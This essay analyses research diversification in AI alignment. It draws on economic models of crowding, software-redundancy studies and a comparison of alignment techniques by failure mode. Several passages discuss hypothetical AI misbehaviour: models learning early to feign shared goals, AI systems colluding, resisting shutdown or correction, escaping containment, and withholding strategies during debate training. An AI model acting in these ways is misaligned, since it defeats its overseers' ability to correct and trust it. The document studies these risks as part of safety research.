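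Dasgupta and Maskin's model is consistent with this. If moving apart only reduced the correlation, the two teams would go to opposite ends of the range, which would also be best for society. In the example, if the alternative project had the same 0.3 chance as the shared one, moving would raise a team's expected payoff from 0.15 to 0.255, so it would leave. Crowding occurs because the alternative is worse in some other way. A new alignment agenda may have no established tools, few experienced mentors and no obvious place to publish, all of which make it less attractive to the group that would have to start it.

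Dasgupta and Maskin show that in many cases competing teams take too much risk as well as crowding into similar projects. In their example, one team's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. The other team can choose a project with the same range or one with a range of 3 to 6. The wider range raises society's expected result by 0.22 and the team's own expected reward by 0.28. The team gains more than society because it sometimes takes the prize from a rival that has done well. A field could therefore be full of risky projects that all depend on the same assumption.

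### Crowding into popular areas

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, teams try to solve one problem in different ways. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, study how a fixed number of researchers divide themselves among different problems, and find that too many work on the "hot" ones with the highest expected returns.

Their example has two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. One researcher solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. In a single round, sending both to the more valuable problem has the same expected value as sending one to each, 1.5. If there is a second round, in which both work on the most valuable problem still unsolved, the expected total is about 2.55 if they split up in the first round and 2.5 if they both start on the more valuable problem.

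The researchers still crowd onto the more valuable problem, because joining a colleague there brings an expected reward of 1.25 over the two rounds, compared with about 0.90 for taking the other problem. A researcher who joins a crowded problem gets an equal share of the expected reward, even though most of that share would otherwise have gone to colleagues.

In a standard model of patent races with many problems and researchers, problems above a certain value also attract too many people and those below it too few. For one family of distributions of problem values, the best division of researchers is worth up to about 20% more than the one competition produces. That figure assumes people never move to a new problem after solving one, and Hopenhayn and Squintani expect much larger losses when they do.

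The result holds even though researchers receive the full social value of what they discover, so stronger patents would not help. It arises because nobody owns an unsolved problem, so nobody can limit how many people work on it. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidies for less profitable or less feasible lines of research. Their hot areas also include problems that are merely easy, so crowding can leave equally valuable hard problems neglected.

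### Credit for being first

Philosophers of science have been more optimistic about competition. Scientists usually give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) argues that this priority rule helps divide researchers efficiently among projects, especially when a second success adds little.

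Strevens compares the priority rule with a scheme he calls Marge, which pays scientists for how much they add to their own project's chance of success. Under Marge, the team in the credit example would move, because it adds nothing by staying and would add 0.17 by moving. The priority rule draws more people to the project with the greatest potential than Marge does, and Strevens considers that closer to the best division. Like Kitcher, he thinks that scientists who pursue rewards can divide their work better than scientists who all choose the method most likely to be right.

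Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that this works only if scientists know how many people are working on each project and how each project's chance of success depends on that number, which they rarely do. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a harder one that could succeed just as well if enough people joined it. When all the scientists could see everyone's choices, they divided themselves well under Marge. When each scientist could see fewer of the others' choices, more of them chose the easy project, until nobody worked on the hard one. A scientist who doesn't know how crowded a project is will overestimate how much one more person would add to it.

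Disagreement about how easy the projects were also led scientists to the wrong ones, though the effect was smaller. With 500 scientists, between 1% and 12% wrongly ended up on the easier project in the cases tested. But with 50 scientists, even slight disagreement led about 17% too many to the harder project, so a small field such as alignment may not have the same bias as a large one. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the priority rule would make the crowding worse than under Marge, because it adds another incentive to join the favored project.

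Ignorance can also lead scientists to spread out. In *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler 2011), well-informed scientists all follow up on recent successes, because the next project in a successful field looks better than the first project in a new one. New fields would still be worth starting, since others can build on those that turn out well and drop the rest, but the scientist who starts one doesn't count that benefit. Scientists who haven't heard about the latest success may start a new field instead.

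Mandler gives an example from particle physics. By the late 1960s, much of the field had given up quantum field theory for the newer bootstrap model. A group of Soviet physicists, far from the center of bootstrap research in California, kept working on gauge fields, which later became part of the standard model. Isolation can therefore reduce crowding if researchers can't see the success that everyone else is copying, but it increases crowding if they can't see how many others are on a project.

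The real reward for being first is less extreme than these models assume. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines 1,611 races in which separate teams worked out the structure of the same or nearly the same molecule. The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner, or 44% of the pair's total. The 822 structural biologists surveyed guessed, on average, that the loser would receive 59% fewer citations.

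Milder penalties don't necessarily make teams spread out. If the loser's citations add to the winner's instead of reducing them, two teams that both succeed earn more total credit than one that succeeds alone. Each team in the credit example would then expect about 0.27 in credit from staying, and would move only to a project with at least a 28% chance of success. Scientists exaggerate the penalty, which may keep them further apart.

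Reputation also affects how credit is divided. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, it received 65% of the pair's citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. A little-known team that wins half its races would therefore get about 40% of the credit. If that is its share in the example, it expects 0.12 from staying and 0.139 from moving, so it moves. Small alignment groups that would otherwise compete with a famous company may have a similar reason to work on something else.

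All of these models assume that people can recognize a success. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages scientists from repeating each other's work to check it. This is a particular problem for alignment, where a method can look sound without being safe. A second team on the same project may be useful because it finds the first team's mistake.

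### Research teams and political parties

Rival parties in Bonomi's model differ more than is good for voters, at least when everyone knows what voters want, while Dasgupta and Maskin's teams differ less than is good for society. In both models, the rivals differ less than would be best for the two of them together, because neither receives the benefit that its own move brings the other. But the parties insure each other at the voters' expense, whereas in Dasgupta and Maskin's main model the winner receives the whole social value of its result, so whatever is best for the two teams together is also best for society.

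A concave payoff also affects research teams differently from Bonomi's parties, making a team less willing to move away from a rival. The parties move apart because identical platforms would leave each of them with everything or nothing. A team that shares a project with a rival gets part of the credit whenever the project succeeds, and sharing protects it from the outcome in which only the rival succeeds. In the credit example, if credit is worth its square root, staying is worth 0.212 and moving only 0.155.

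An alignment group can face both kinds of incentive, and which is stronger depends on who rewards it and for what. If its donors have different convictions, it can win loyal support by being different from other groups, as a political party can. If its reward depends on citations, jobs at leading companies or developers adopting its method, it has a reason to stay close to what others are doing.

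### What alignment groups are doing

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits the crowding models better, though most of it is indirect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability published by five leading companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and only 4% of it dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are used, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. Commercial incentives, which Strauss and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because the university figure was only 6%. The count covers safety research in general, so it reveals little about how varied the alignment work is.

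Developers that train similar models have similar safety problems, and a method that works on those models is useful to them right away. They can also discourage research that might embarrass them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who described lengthy reviews by policy, communications and legal staff before publication. Researchers who expected the company to block a paper were less willing to start the project.

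The same article argues that alignment research gathers in a few small clusters instead of spreading across many approaches. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the exact computations inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the recent surge of interest in this field misguided and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that demand for advisers and grants had drawn other language researchers into the field.

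An area may be popular because it is promising, so a surge doesn't prove that it is overcrowded. Groups can also scale back their work in a popular area, as Transformer reports Google DeepMind was doing with some of its mechanistic interpretability work. The supply of researchers is also less fixed than Hopenhayn and Squintani assume. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, so a popular area can grow without taking people from others if there are enough mentors.

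*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the field selects for researchers who work on easy problems, a complaint closer to Muldoon and Weisberg's result. This is one researcher's judgment, not based on a count of projects. It is plausible where careers depend on quick results, because solving an easy problem gives a new researcher something to show an employer.

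Company grants can pull outside researchers in the same direction. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for external researchers whose priority areas included safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse, which a company selling AI agents needs to study anyway. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 for safety research on models with public weights, but pays in credits for Tinker, the company's own product. These credits help researchers run experiments but are of little use to those who work on theory.

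Some companies also pay for work unlike their own. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it devotes much of its internal effort to methods that can keep pace with more capable models. Because today's dominant methods may not scale as expected, it argues, outside researchers should do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work". OpenAI gave $7.5 million for this purpose to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). This is roughly what the crowding models recommend, since a funder who values the extra chance of success pays others to move away from crowded approaches.

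Such a bonus can be small compared with the benefit. In the credit example, a bonus worth slightly more than 0.0055 of credit would persuade the team to move, which would raise the chance of success by 0.119. The bonus has to be larger if the alternative is much less promising, but society can still benefit overall.

The response to the Alignment Project suggests that many researchers would pursue other agendas if someone paid them. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 funded projects include Bengio's Scientist AI, economists' research on how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, and a Stanford team's effort to make the results of training more predictable. Some applicants may have relabeled work they were already doing, so the number of applications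 may overstate how many people changed their research because of the funding.

The fund totals £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. UK AISI first planned to take applications for another round in the summer of 2026. According to the program's web page, *The Alignment Project*, AISI later considered it unlikely that it would run a similar program that year, but still expected to offer other academic grants.

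## How much protection is lost when approaches fail together?

OpenAI asked outside researchers for work "uncorrelated" with the dominant methods. The value of such work depends on how much protection a field loses when its approaches tend to fail together. Investors and reliability engineers have formulas for this loss.

### The risk that averaging can't remove

Suppose an investor divides money equally among *n* items. Each item's result has a variance of σ², and any two results have a correlation of ρ. If we add up the results, the variance of the sum includes σ² for each of the *n* items and ρσ² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Each item gets only 1/*n* of the money, so we divide by *n*²:

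variance = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

As *n* grows, (1 − ρ)/*n* shrinks toward zero, but ρ stays the same. If ρ is 0.3, five items leave 44% of the original variance, ten leave 37% and a hundred leave 31%, and adding more can't bring it below 30%.

When ρ is positive, we can think of each result as having a part that all the items share and a part of its own. The separate parts tend to cancel in the average, because some items do well while others do badly. The shared part is the same in every item, so averaging doesn't change it.

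Negative correlation gives even more protection. Two items with a correlation of −1 cancel completely, and the potatoes and grapes might come close. But a third item can't be the opposite of both, because moving against one would mean moving with the other. In general, the correlations among *n* items can't all be below −1/(*n* − 1), so the agendas in a large field can't all strongly offset one another.

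Under a best-of payoff, what matters instead is the chance that everything fails at once.

### Why separate work can fail together

Engineers faced this problem when they began to use software in aircraft and nuclear plants. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and compares their answers. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its flaps and slats. Engineers hoped that programs from separate teams would fail independently. If they did, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million.

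Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic. For any input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. This measures how hard the input is. Two teams that work independently both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². If *p* is the average of θ over all inputs, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is

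*E*[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ).

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be *p*² alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely in practice. Programs can fail together even if the teams never talk or copy each other's work, because when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

The same formula applies to safety techniques if we replace inputs with the conditions a technique might face. Suppose each technique fails with probability 0.19 in half of conditions and 0.01 in the rest, an average of 0.1. Two techniques then fail together with probability

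½ × 0.19² + ½ × 0.01² = 0.0181,

instead of 0.01. The table compares this with two other cases that have the same average. In the last column, every technique is certain to fail in 1% of conditions and has a 9.1% chance of failing in the others.

| Number of techniques | Chance all fail: 0.1 in every condition | Chance all fail: 0.19 or 0.01 | Chance all fail: certain failure in 1% of conditions |
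|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 0.0182 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00012 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.00000003 | 0.01 |

In the 0.19-or-0.01 case, all ten techniques fail together about 300 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, though still only about once in 33 million. When they share a blind spot, all ten fail 1% of the time, which is 100 million times as often as with independent failures, so they protect no better than two independent techniques would.

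The correlation between any two techniques' failures is about 0.09 in both of these cases, so a developer who measured only how often pairs fail together couldn't tell a tolerable problem from a severe one. Eckhardt and Lee likewise doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together.

The same mathematics applies to machinery. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system that needs only one of its two identical pumps to start. If every pump of that type fails in 10% of environments and none fails in the rest, the second pump adds no protection.

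This section has so far assumed that one working technique is enough. If a system follows the majority, adding members can make it less reliable. On an input that defeats 60% of programs, a single program fails 60% of the time, but a majority vote of three fails about 65% of the time. Voting still helps if most inputs are easier than that. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails twice in 10,000 uses, and a majority vote of five fails about a hundredth as often. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail less than 1/100,000 as often as a single program.

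### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If θ*A* and θ*B* measure how hard each input is for methods *A* and *B*, the chance that both programs fail is

*p*A *p*B + Cov(θ*A*, θ*B*).

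The covariance is positive if the two approaches tend to fail in the same conditions, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. A negative covariance makes the pair safer than independence would. Suppose *A* fails with probability 0.19 in half of conditions and 0.01 in the rest, and *B* does the reverse. The chance that both fail is then 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.0019, about a fifth of the 0.01 that independence would give. The pair is also safer than three approaches of type *A*, since the chance that all three fail is 0.0034.

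A method that isn't very good on its own can still be useful in combination with another. Suppose *B* fails with probability 0.1 where *A* is weak and 0.9 where *A* is strong. *B* fails half the time overall, five times as often as *A*, but *A* and *B* fail together with probability 0.014, compared with 0.0181 for two methods of type *A*. But if *B*'s chance of failure where *A* is weak rises to 0.2, *A* and *B* fail together with probability 0.0235, and two methods of type *A* are safer.

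Engineers can rarely make this calculation, because they don't know how hard each condition is for each method. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Using different methods can still help when the covariance is positive, because a mixed pair is never worse than the average of an *AA* pair and a *BB* pair. Littlewood and Miller show that if several methods are equally good in the relevant respects and one success is enough, it is best to spread the programs over them as evenly as possible. With five programs and three methods, *AABBC* is better than *AAABC*. They found no such simple rule for systems in which two of three programs must work, and there a mixed system can even be worse than a single-method one.

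### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

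The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave correct answers on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures with 99% confidence.

In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared education at one university doesn't explain the result. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds its results. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attribute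 these mistakes to gaps in the students' mathematical knowledge, not to an unclear specification.

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), argued that the students' programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment that had found few identical faults among six programs.

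In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults can miss shared failures. Knight and Leveson also argued that the UCLA specification was so detailed that it left the programmers little room to produce different designs.

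Later evidence supported them. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan et al., 1991) reports a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. These programs also did not fail independently. The team included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics.

Still, a group of programs can be much more reliable than a single program even if its members fail together more often than independent programs would. In the 1986 experiment, on average, a single program failed on 0.07% of tests and a group of three that voted failed on 0.004%. The groups were therefore about 17 times as reliable, although independence would have brought their failure rate down to about 0.0001%. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, and that a team with a limited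 budget might do better to spend it all on improving one program.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used five coding tools, 23 AI models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs that came from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. Many programs had made the same geometric mistake of drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them.

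Majority voting helped again, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group of three failed only 419. In each of the three languages, 419 was also the number of tests that at least two programs failed. Voting removed failures that only one program in a group had, but it could not correct a mistake that most of the group shared. Ron and colleagues tested only one specification, so the size of the effect may differ for others, but changing the tool and the language did not guarantee different weaknesses.

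### Failed techniques and failed agendas

The same formulas apply when a deployed technique fails to stop a dangerous action and when a research agenda fails to produce any usable method. For a technique, a condition is a situation that the AI system encounters, such as an unfamiliar task. For an agenda, it is a state of the world.

A deployed system encounters many situations, so even a rare shared failure matters. If all its safety techniques fail together in 1% of situations, the chance that this happens at least once in 100 unrelated situations is 63%. The risk is higher if an attacker, or the AI system itself, can seek out those situations.

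Testing can't easily rule out that techniques fail together. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 random demands without a failure before engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. Reaching the same confidence in the rate of one in 10 billion that independence implies for ten techniques would take about 46 billion demands without a failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is this low. A safety claim that depends on multiplying small probabilities therefore needs other evidence that the techniques have different weaknesses.

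Research agendas face only one state of the world. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of five agendas has a 55% chance of success if it is easy and 5% if it is hard. Each has a 30% chance overall. If they were independent, at least one would succeed with a probability of 83%. But they share the risk that alignment is hard, so the actual figure is

½ × (1 − 0.45⁵) + ½ × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 60%.

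A funder could raise this to 70% by adding five more agendas of the same kind. Adding just one agenda with a 5% chance in the easy case and a 30% chance in the hard case would raise it to 72%. That agenda's overall chance of success is only 17.5%, lower than any of the others, but it is most likely to succeed in the hard case, where the others are most likely to fail. The number of agendas matters less here than whether they fail under different conditions. To choose the sixth agenda well, the funder has to know which conditions would make the first five fail.

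## Do current alignment approaches fail for the same reasons?

To find an agenda with different weaknesses, a funder first needs to know what would make existing agendas fail. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai try to identify these conditions in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some failure modes are specific to one family of techniques. Debate, for instance, may fail if it is no easier to persuade people of truths than of falsehoods. Dung and Mai concentrate on conditions that could affect many families, since these could make several protections fail together.

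### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Three of the seven techniques they compare are learning from human feedback, debate and Scientist AI. The other four are:

- **AI feedback:** a model rates another model's answers according to written principles, replacing some or all of the human raters.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system, in the hope that the system will end up performing better than its supervisor.
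- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. It stands in for interpretability in the comparison.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do. Developers use the combined result to train a better system, then repeat the process.

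For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether each of seven conditions would undermine it. They relied on published research and their own reasoning, and ran no experiments.

One condition is that developers can't or won't bear the safety tax, meaning the performance, money or time they give up to make a system safe. Building only systems as weak as those of 2010 would prevent an AI catastrophe, but hardly anyone would agree to this. Human feedback doesn't have this problem because it also makes products more useful. A Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. The safety tax for debate is unclear because debate involves several AI agents, several rounds and a human judge, but reward models might take over most of the judging.

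AI might also become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. People can't give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own abilities. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training use one generation of AI to train the next, so a large jump between generations could leave the supervisor too far behind. Dung and Mai doubt that debate, though meant for superhuman systems, would work at every level of capability, since gorillas could not judge a debate between humans in any format. They expect representation engineering to keep working because it acts on the parts of the network that drive a behavior.

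A third danger is that systems learn early in training to pretend to share people's goals. This could undermine any method based on feedback, as well as representation engineering, which developers apply only after a system has acquired its abilities. Debate might expose the pretense, because honest debaters can win under idealized assumptions. Scientist AI should avoid the problem, because deception arguably requires pursuing goals, which Scientist AI is designed not to do.

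Collusion between AI systems threatens techniques in which one system trains or checks another. It doesn't threaten human feedback, where people do the rating.

Training a language model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in many unrelated areas, a more recently discovered problem called emergent misalignment. Researchers have seen this in models trained with human feedback, and Dung and Mai see no strong reason to think that AI feedback, weak-to-strong training or debate would prevent it. Representation engineering might prevent it, because the bad behavior is linked to recognizable patterns inside the model.

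Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and debate also assume that judging an answer is substantially easier than producing one. If it isn't, all four could fail.

The last condition is dangerous generalization, in which a system behaves well in training but not in new situations. It threatens every technique except Scientist AI, which doesn't rely on training an agent to behave well.

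In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable.

| Technique | High safety tax | Extreme or sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as producing | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
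| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Cheap techniques share their weaknesses

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes, and the last two also share a sixth, collusion. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge collection of text, which is how the leading developers already build their systems. This makes the techniques easy to adopt, but it also gives them similar weaknesses. A developer who uses all three therefore has less protection than three techniques with unrelated weaknesses would give.

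Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses but cost much more. Competing companies therefore have a reason to choose cheaper techniques, which are the most likely to fail together. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly financed projects could pursue the two expensive approaches. They consider Scientist AI the more tractable one because it doesn't depend on human annotation and has no obvious limit on its performance. Public money can pay for the research, but a developer must still be willing to use the result.

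Debate and representation engineering partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Debate might catch early deception, while representation engineering should withstand rapid progress, collusion, emergent misalignment and the difficulty of judging answers. The only weakness they clearly share is dangerous generalization. Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more research on fitting debate into standard training, although they know of no state-of-the-art model that uses it. Adding representation engineering, which is cheap, doesn't make debate more affordable, so a developer who refuses to pay for debate would be left with representation engineering alone.

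Scientist AI and representation engineering have even less in common, sharing no failure mode in the table even if every "unclear" turns out to be a "yes". A developer could use a Scientist AI to check the actions of an ordinary agent whose internals researchers had adjusted. Dung and Mai don't discuss this combination, which would still depend on someone paying for the Scientist AI.

A technique can also be useful as a backup. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers would benefit from having ready a different training method that made such resistance less likely. A broad search can provide these backups even if developers never combine the techniques.

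### How far to trust the table

Some entries in Dung and Mai's table conflict with their explanations in the text. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from early deception and collusion, but they describe both as possible problems in the text. They also name debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that early deception might not affect, so the table's early deception entry for iterated amplification is probably wrong. The table lists the effect of extreme progress on Scientist AI as unclear, but in the text they call it a failure mode. These mismatches appear in both the October 2025 preprint and the version published in July 2026.

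These differences affect the ranking. Dung and Mai conclude that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes. But representation engineering, which is cheap, has only two in their table, the same as iterated amplification. If their text is right instead, iterated amplification has four. The link between few failure modes and high cost is therefore weaker than they suggest in their summary.

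Counting failure modes also favors techniques that nobody has tried on a large scale. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by experimenting on models built in the usual way. Nobody has trained a leading system by iterated amplification, so its practical problems have had little chance to appear. Avoiding all seven conditions also doesn't show that a technique works.

Several of the judgments are open to dispute. Debate counts as safe from early deception, but according to Buhl and colleagues, that depends on debaters not holding back good strategies during training, and a deceptive system might hold them back. Representation engineering counts as safe from extreme progress, but researchers may find a far more capable system harder to understand.

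Even if every entry were correct, the table would not give the probability that two techniques fail together. Suppose early deception has a 10% chance of arising and two techniques are vulnerable to it, so both have a "yes" in the table. If early deception gives each technique an independent 10% chance of failing, both fail for this reason with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If it is certain to defeat them both, the probability is 10%.

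Some of the seven columns overlap, so they can't be counted as seven separate risks. If answers are hard to judge, human feedback will fail at a lower level of AI capability, so the column for that difficulty overlaps with the one for extreme progress. Early deception and dangerous generalization can both produce a system that behaves well only during training. Two techniques with five failure modes in common might therefore share fewer than five distinct problems. A single very likely failure mode could also matter more than all the others.

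The comparison also leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and controls on how people use AI. Dung and Mai consider these promising parts of defense in depth because they work so differently.

### Do most proposals miss the same hard problems?

Some critics think the overlap is much greater. In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One reason is that an alignment method developed on weak systems has to keep working on far more powerful ones, where humanity could fail to survive the first serious mistake.

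A month later Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reviewed a series of research plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expected that at some point an AI's abilities would carry over to new areas much better than its good behavior would. He thought most of the plans did not address this problem.

In Dung and Mai's terms, Soares was worried about sudden progress combined with dangerous generalization. No technique in their table is clearly safe from both. Representation engineering and iterated amplification are vulnerable to dangerous generalization, and Scientist AI may be vulnerable to extreme progress. So their analysis is compatible with Soares's claim, even though it finds differences among the techniques.

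If the critics are right, there is a limit to how much adding more agendas of the current kind can help. In the earlier example, alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If no agenda of the current kind could succeed in the hard case, the field's chance of success could never rise above 50%, however many were added. This is an objection to the present selection of agendas, not to diversification.

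Another objection is that defense in depth usually protects something that already works, such as an airliner, from occasional accidents. A misaligned AI may be unsafe even when it is operating normally. Similarly, nobody would expect to get a working fusion reactor by combining features from twenty that don't work, especially since some of those features would interfere with each other. This is a good reason to doubt that combining partial techniques will make a system aligned. It is a weaker objection to trying many methods in search of one that works, because developers can discard those that fail.

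Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback and iterated amplification, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn from earlier failures by testing methods on weaker systems and improving them. On this view, finding a weakness that current methods share is a normal part of research, and researchers may be able to fix it. The disagreement depends largely on whether weaker systems fail in similar ways to dangerous ones.

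*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes a more general version of the critics' claim. All training methods must generalize from a finite set of preferences, examples or principles, and all of them optimize an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Checking the finished system doesn't fully solve this, because no finite number of observations can generally prove that it will behave well in an unlimited range of situations. For some kinds of system, no general procedure can determine whether the system will behave well.

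These limits apply to both human and AI feedback, so switching between them doesn't help. But the computational results are about the worst case, and according to the same work, people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. Methods without a complete guarantee may still differ greatly in how often and in what circumstances they fail.

### Which hard problems are researchers working on?

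Readers can use the annual Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety to check whether researchers are ignoring the hard problems. Its *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches research agendas to 13 problems from a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad. An agenda can match more than one problem.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals generalize badly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
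| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Different goals lead to similar dangerous subgoals, such as self-preservation | 8 |
| A contained AI might escape | 8 |
| AI systems have reasons to resist shutdown or correction | 6 |
| Actions that prevent catastrophe should be fair and not concentrate power | 4 |
| Humans may be unable to negotiate meaningfully with a superintelligence | 3 |
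| AI with humanlike minds or goals may still be unsafe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Actions that prevent catastrophe may need dangerous AI abilities | 1 |
| The necessary plans may be too complex for humans to check | 0 |

The counts are hard to reconcile with the claim that almost nobody works on the hard problems. Bad generalization, the problem closest to Soares's concern, has more agendas than any other. But the top three problems account for 79 of the 128 matches, and several others have almost none. Much less work addresses resistance to shutdown than bad generalization, although Yudkowsky considers both central.

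The matches are Shallow Review's best guesses about which problems an agenda would affect, so they measure aims rather than progress. Soares could reply that an agenda may mention bad generalization without having a plausible way to prevent it. The counts also don't reflect how many researchers or how much money each agenda has. The list reflects one view of the field, so a low count may partly mean that other researchers consider the problem less important.

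Research can still be diversified when many agendas address the same problem. If twenty-nine attempts to prevent bad generalization depend on different assumptions, some could succeed where others fail.

Two entries in the review suggest that agendas with different methods can share assumptions. Shallow Review's *Inference-time* (2025) covers steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Shallow Review's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) covers asking a model for mild misbehavior during training so that it doesn't become more inclined to behave badly in general. The methods act at different stages, but both entries contain the same long list of assumptions, including that progress is generally smooth, that deception is difficult for a model that has not practiced it, and that models learn roughly humanlike concepts.

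If progress comes in sudden jumps, both methods could fail. The nearly identical wording suggests that the reviewers used a standard list for a family of methods, so it may exaggerate how closely the two depend on the same conditions. Still, a funder who sorted agendas by technique alone would miss the assumptions they share.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Measurements would make judgments about shared weaknesses more convincing, but the best available measurements compare AI models instead of alignment techniques. They matter for AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and debates with AI judges because all three can use one model to train or check another. If both models make the same mistake, the check fails even without collusion.

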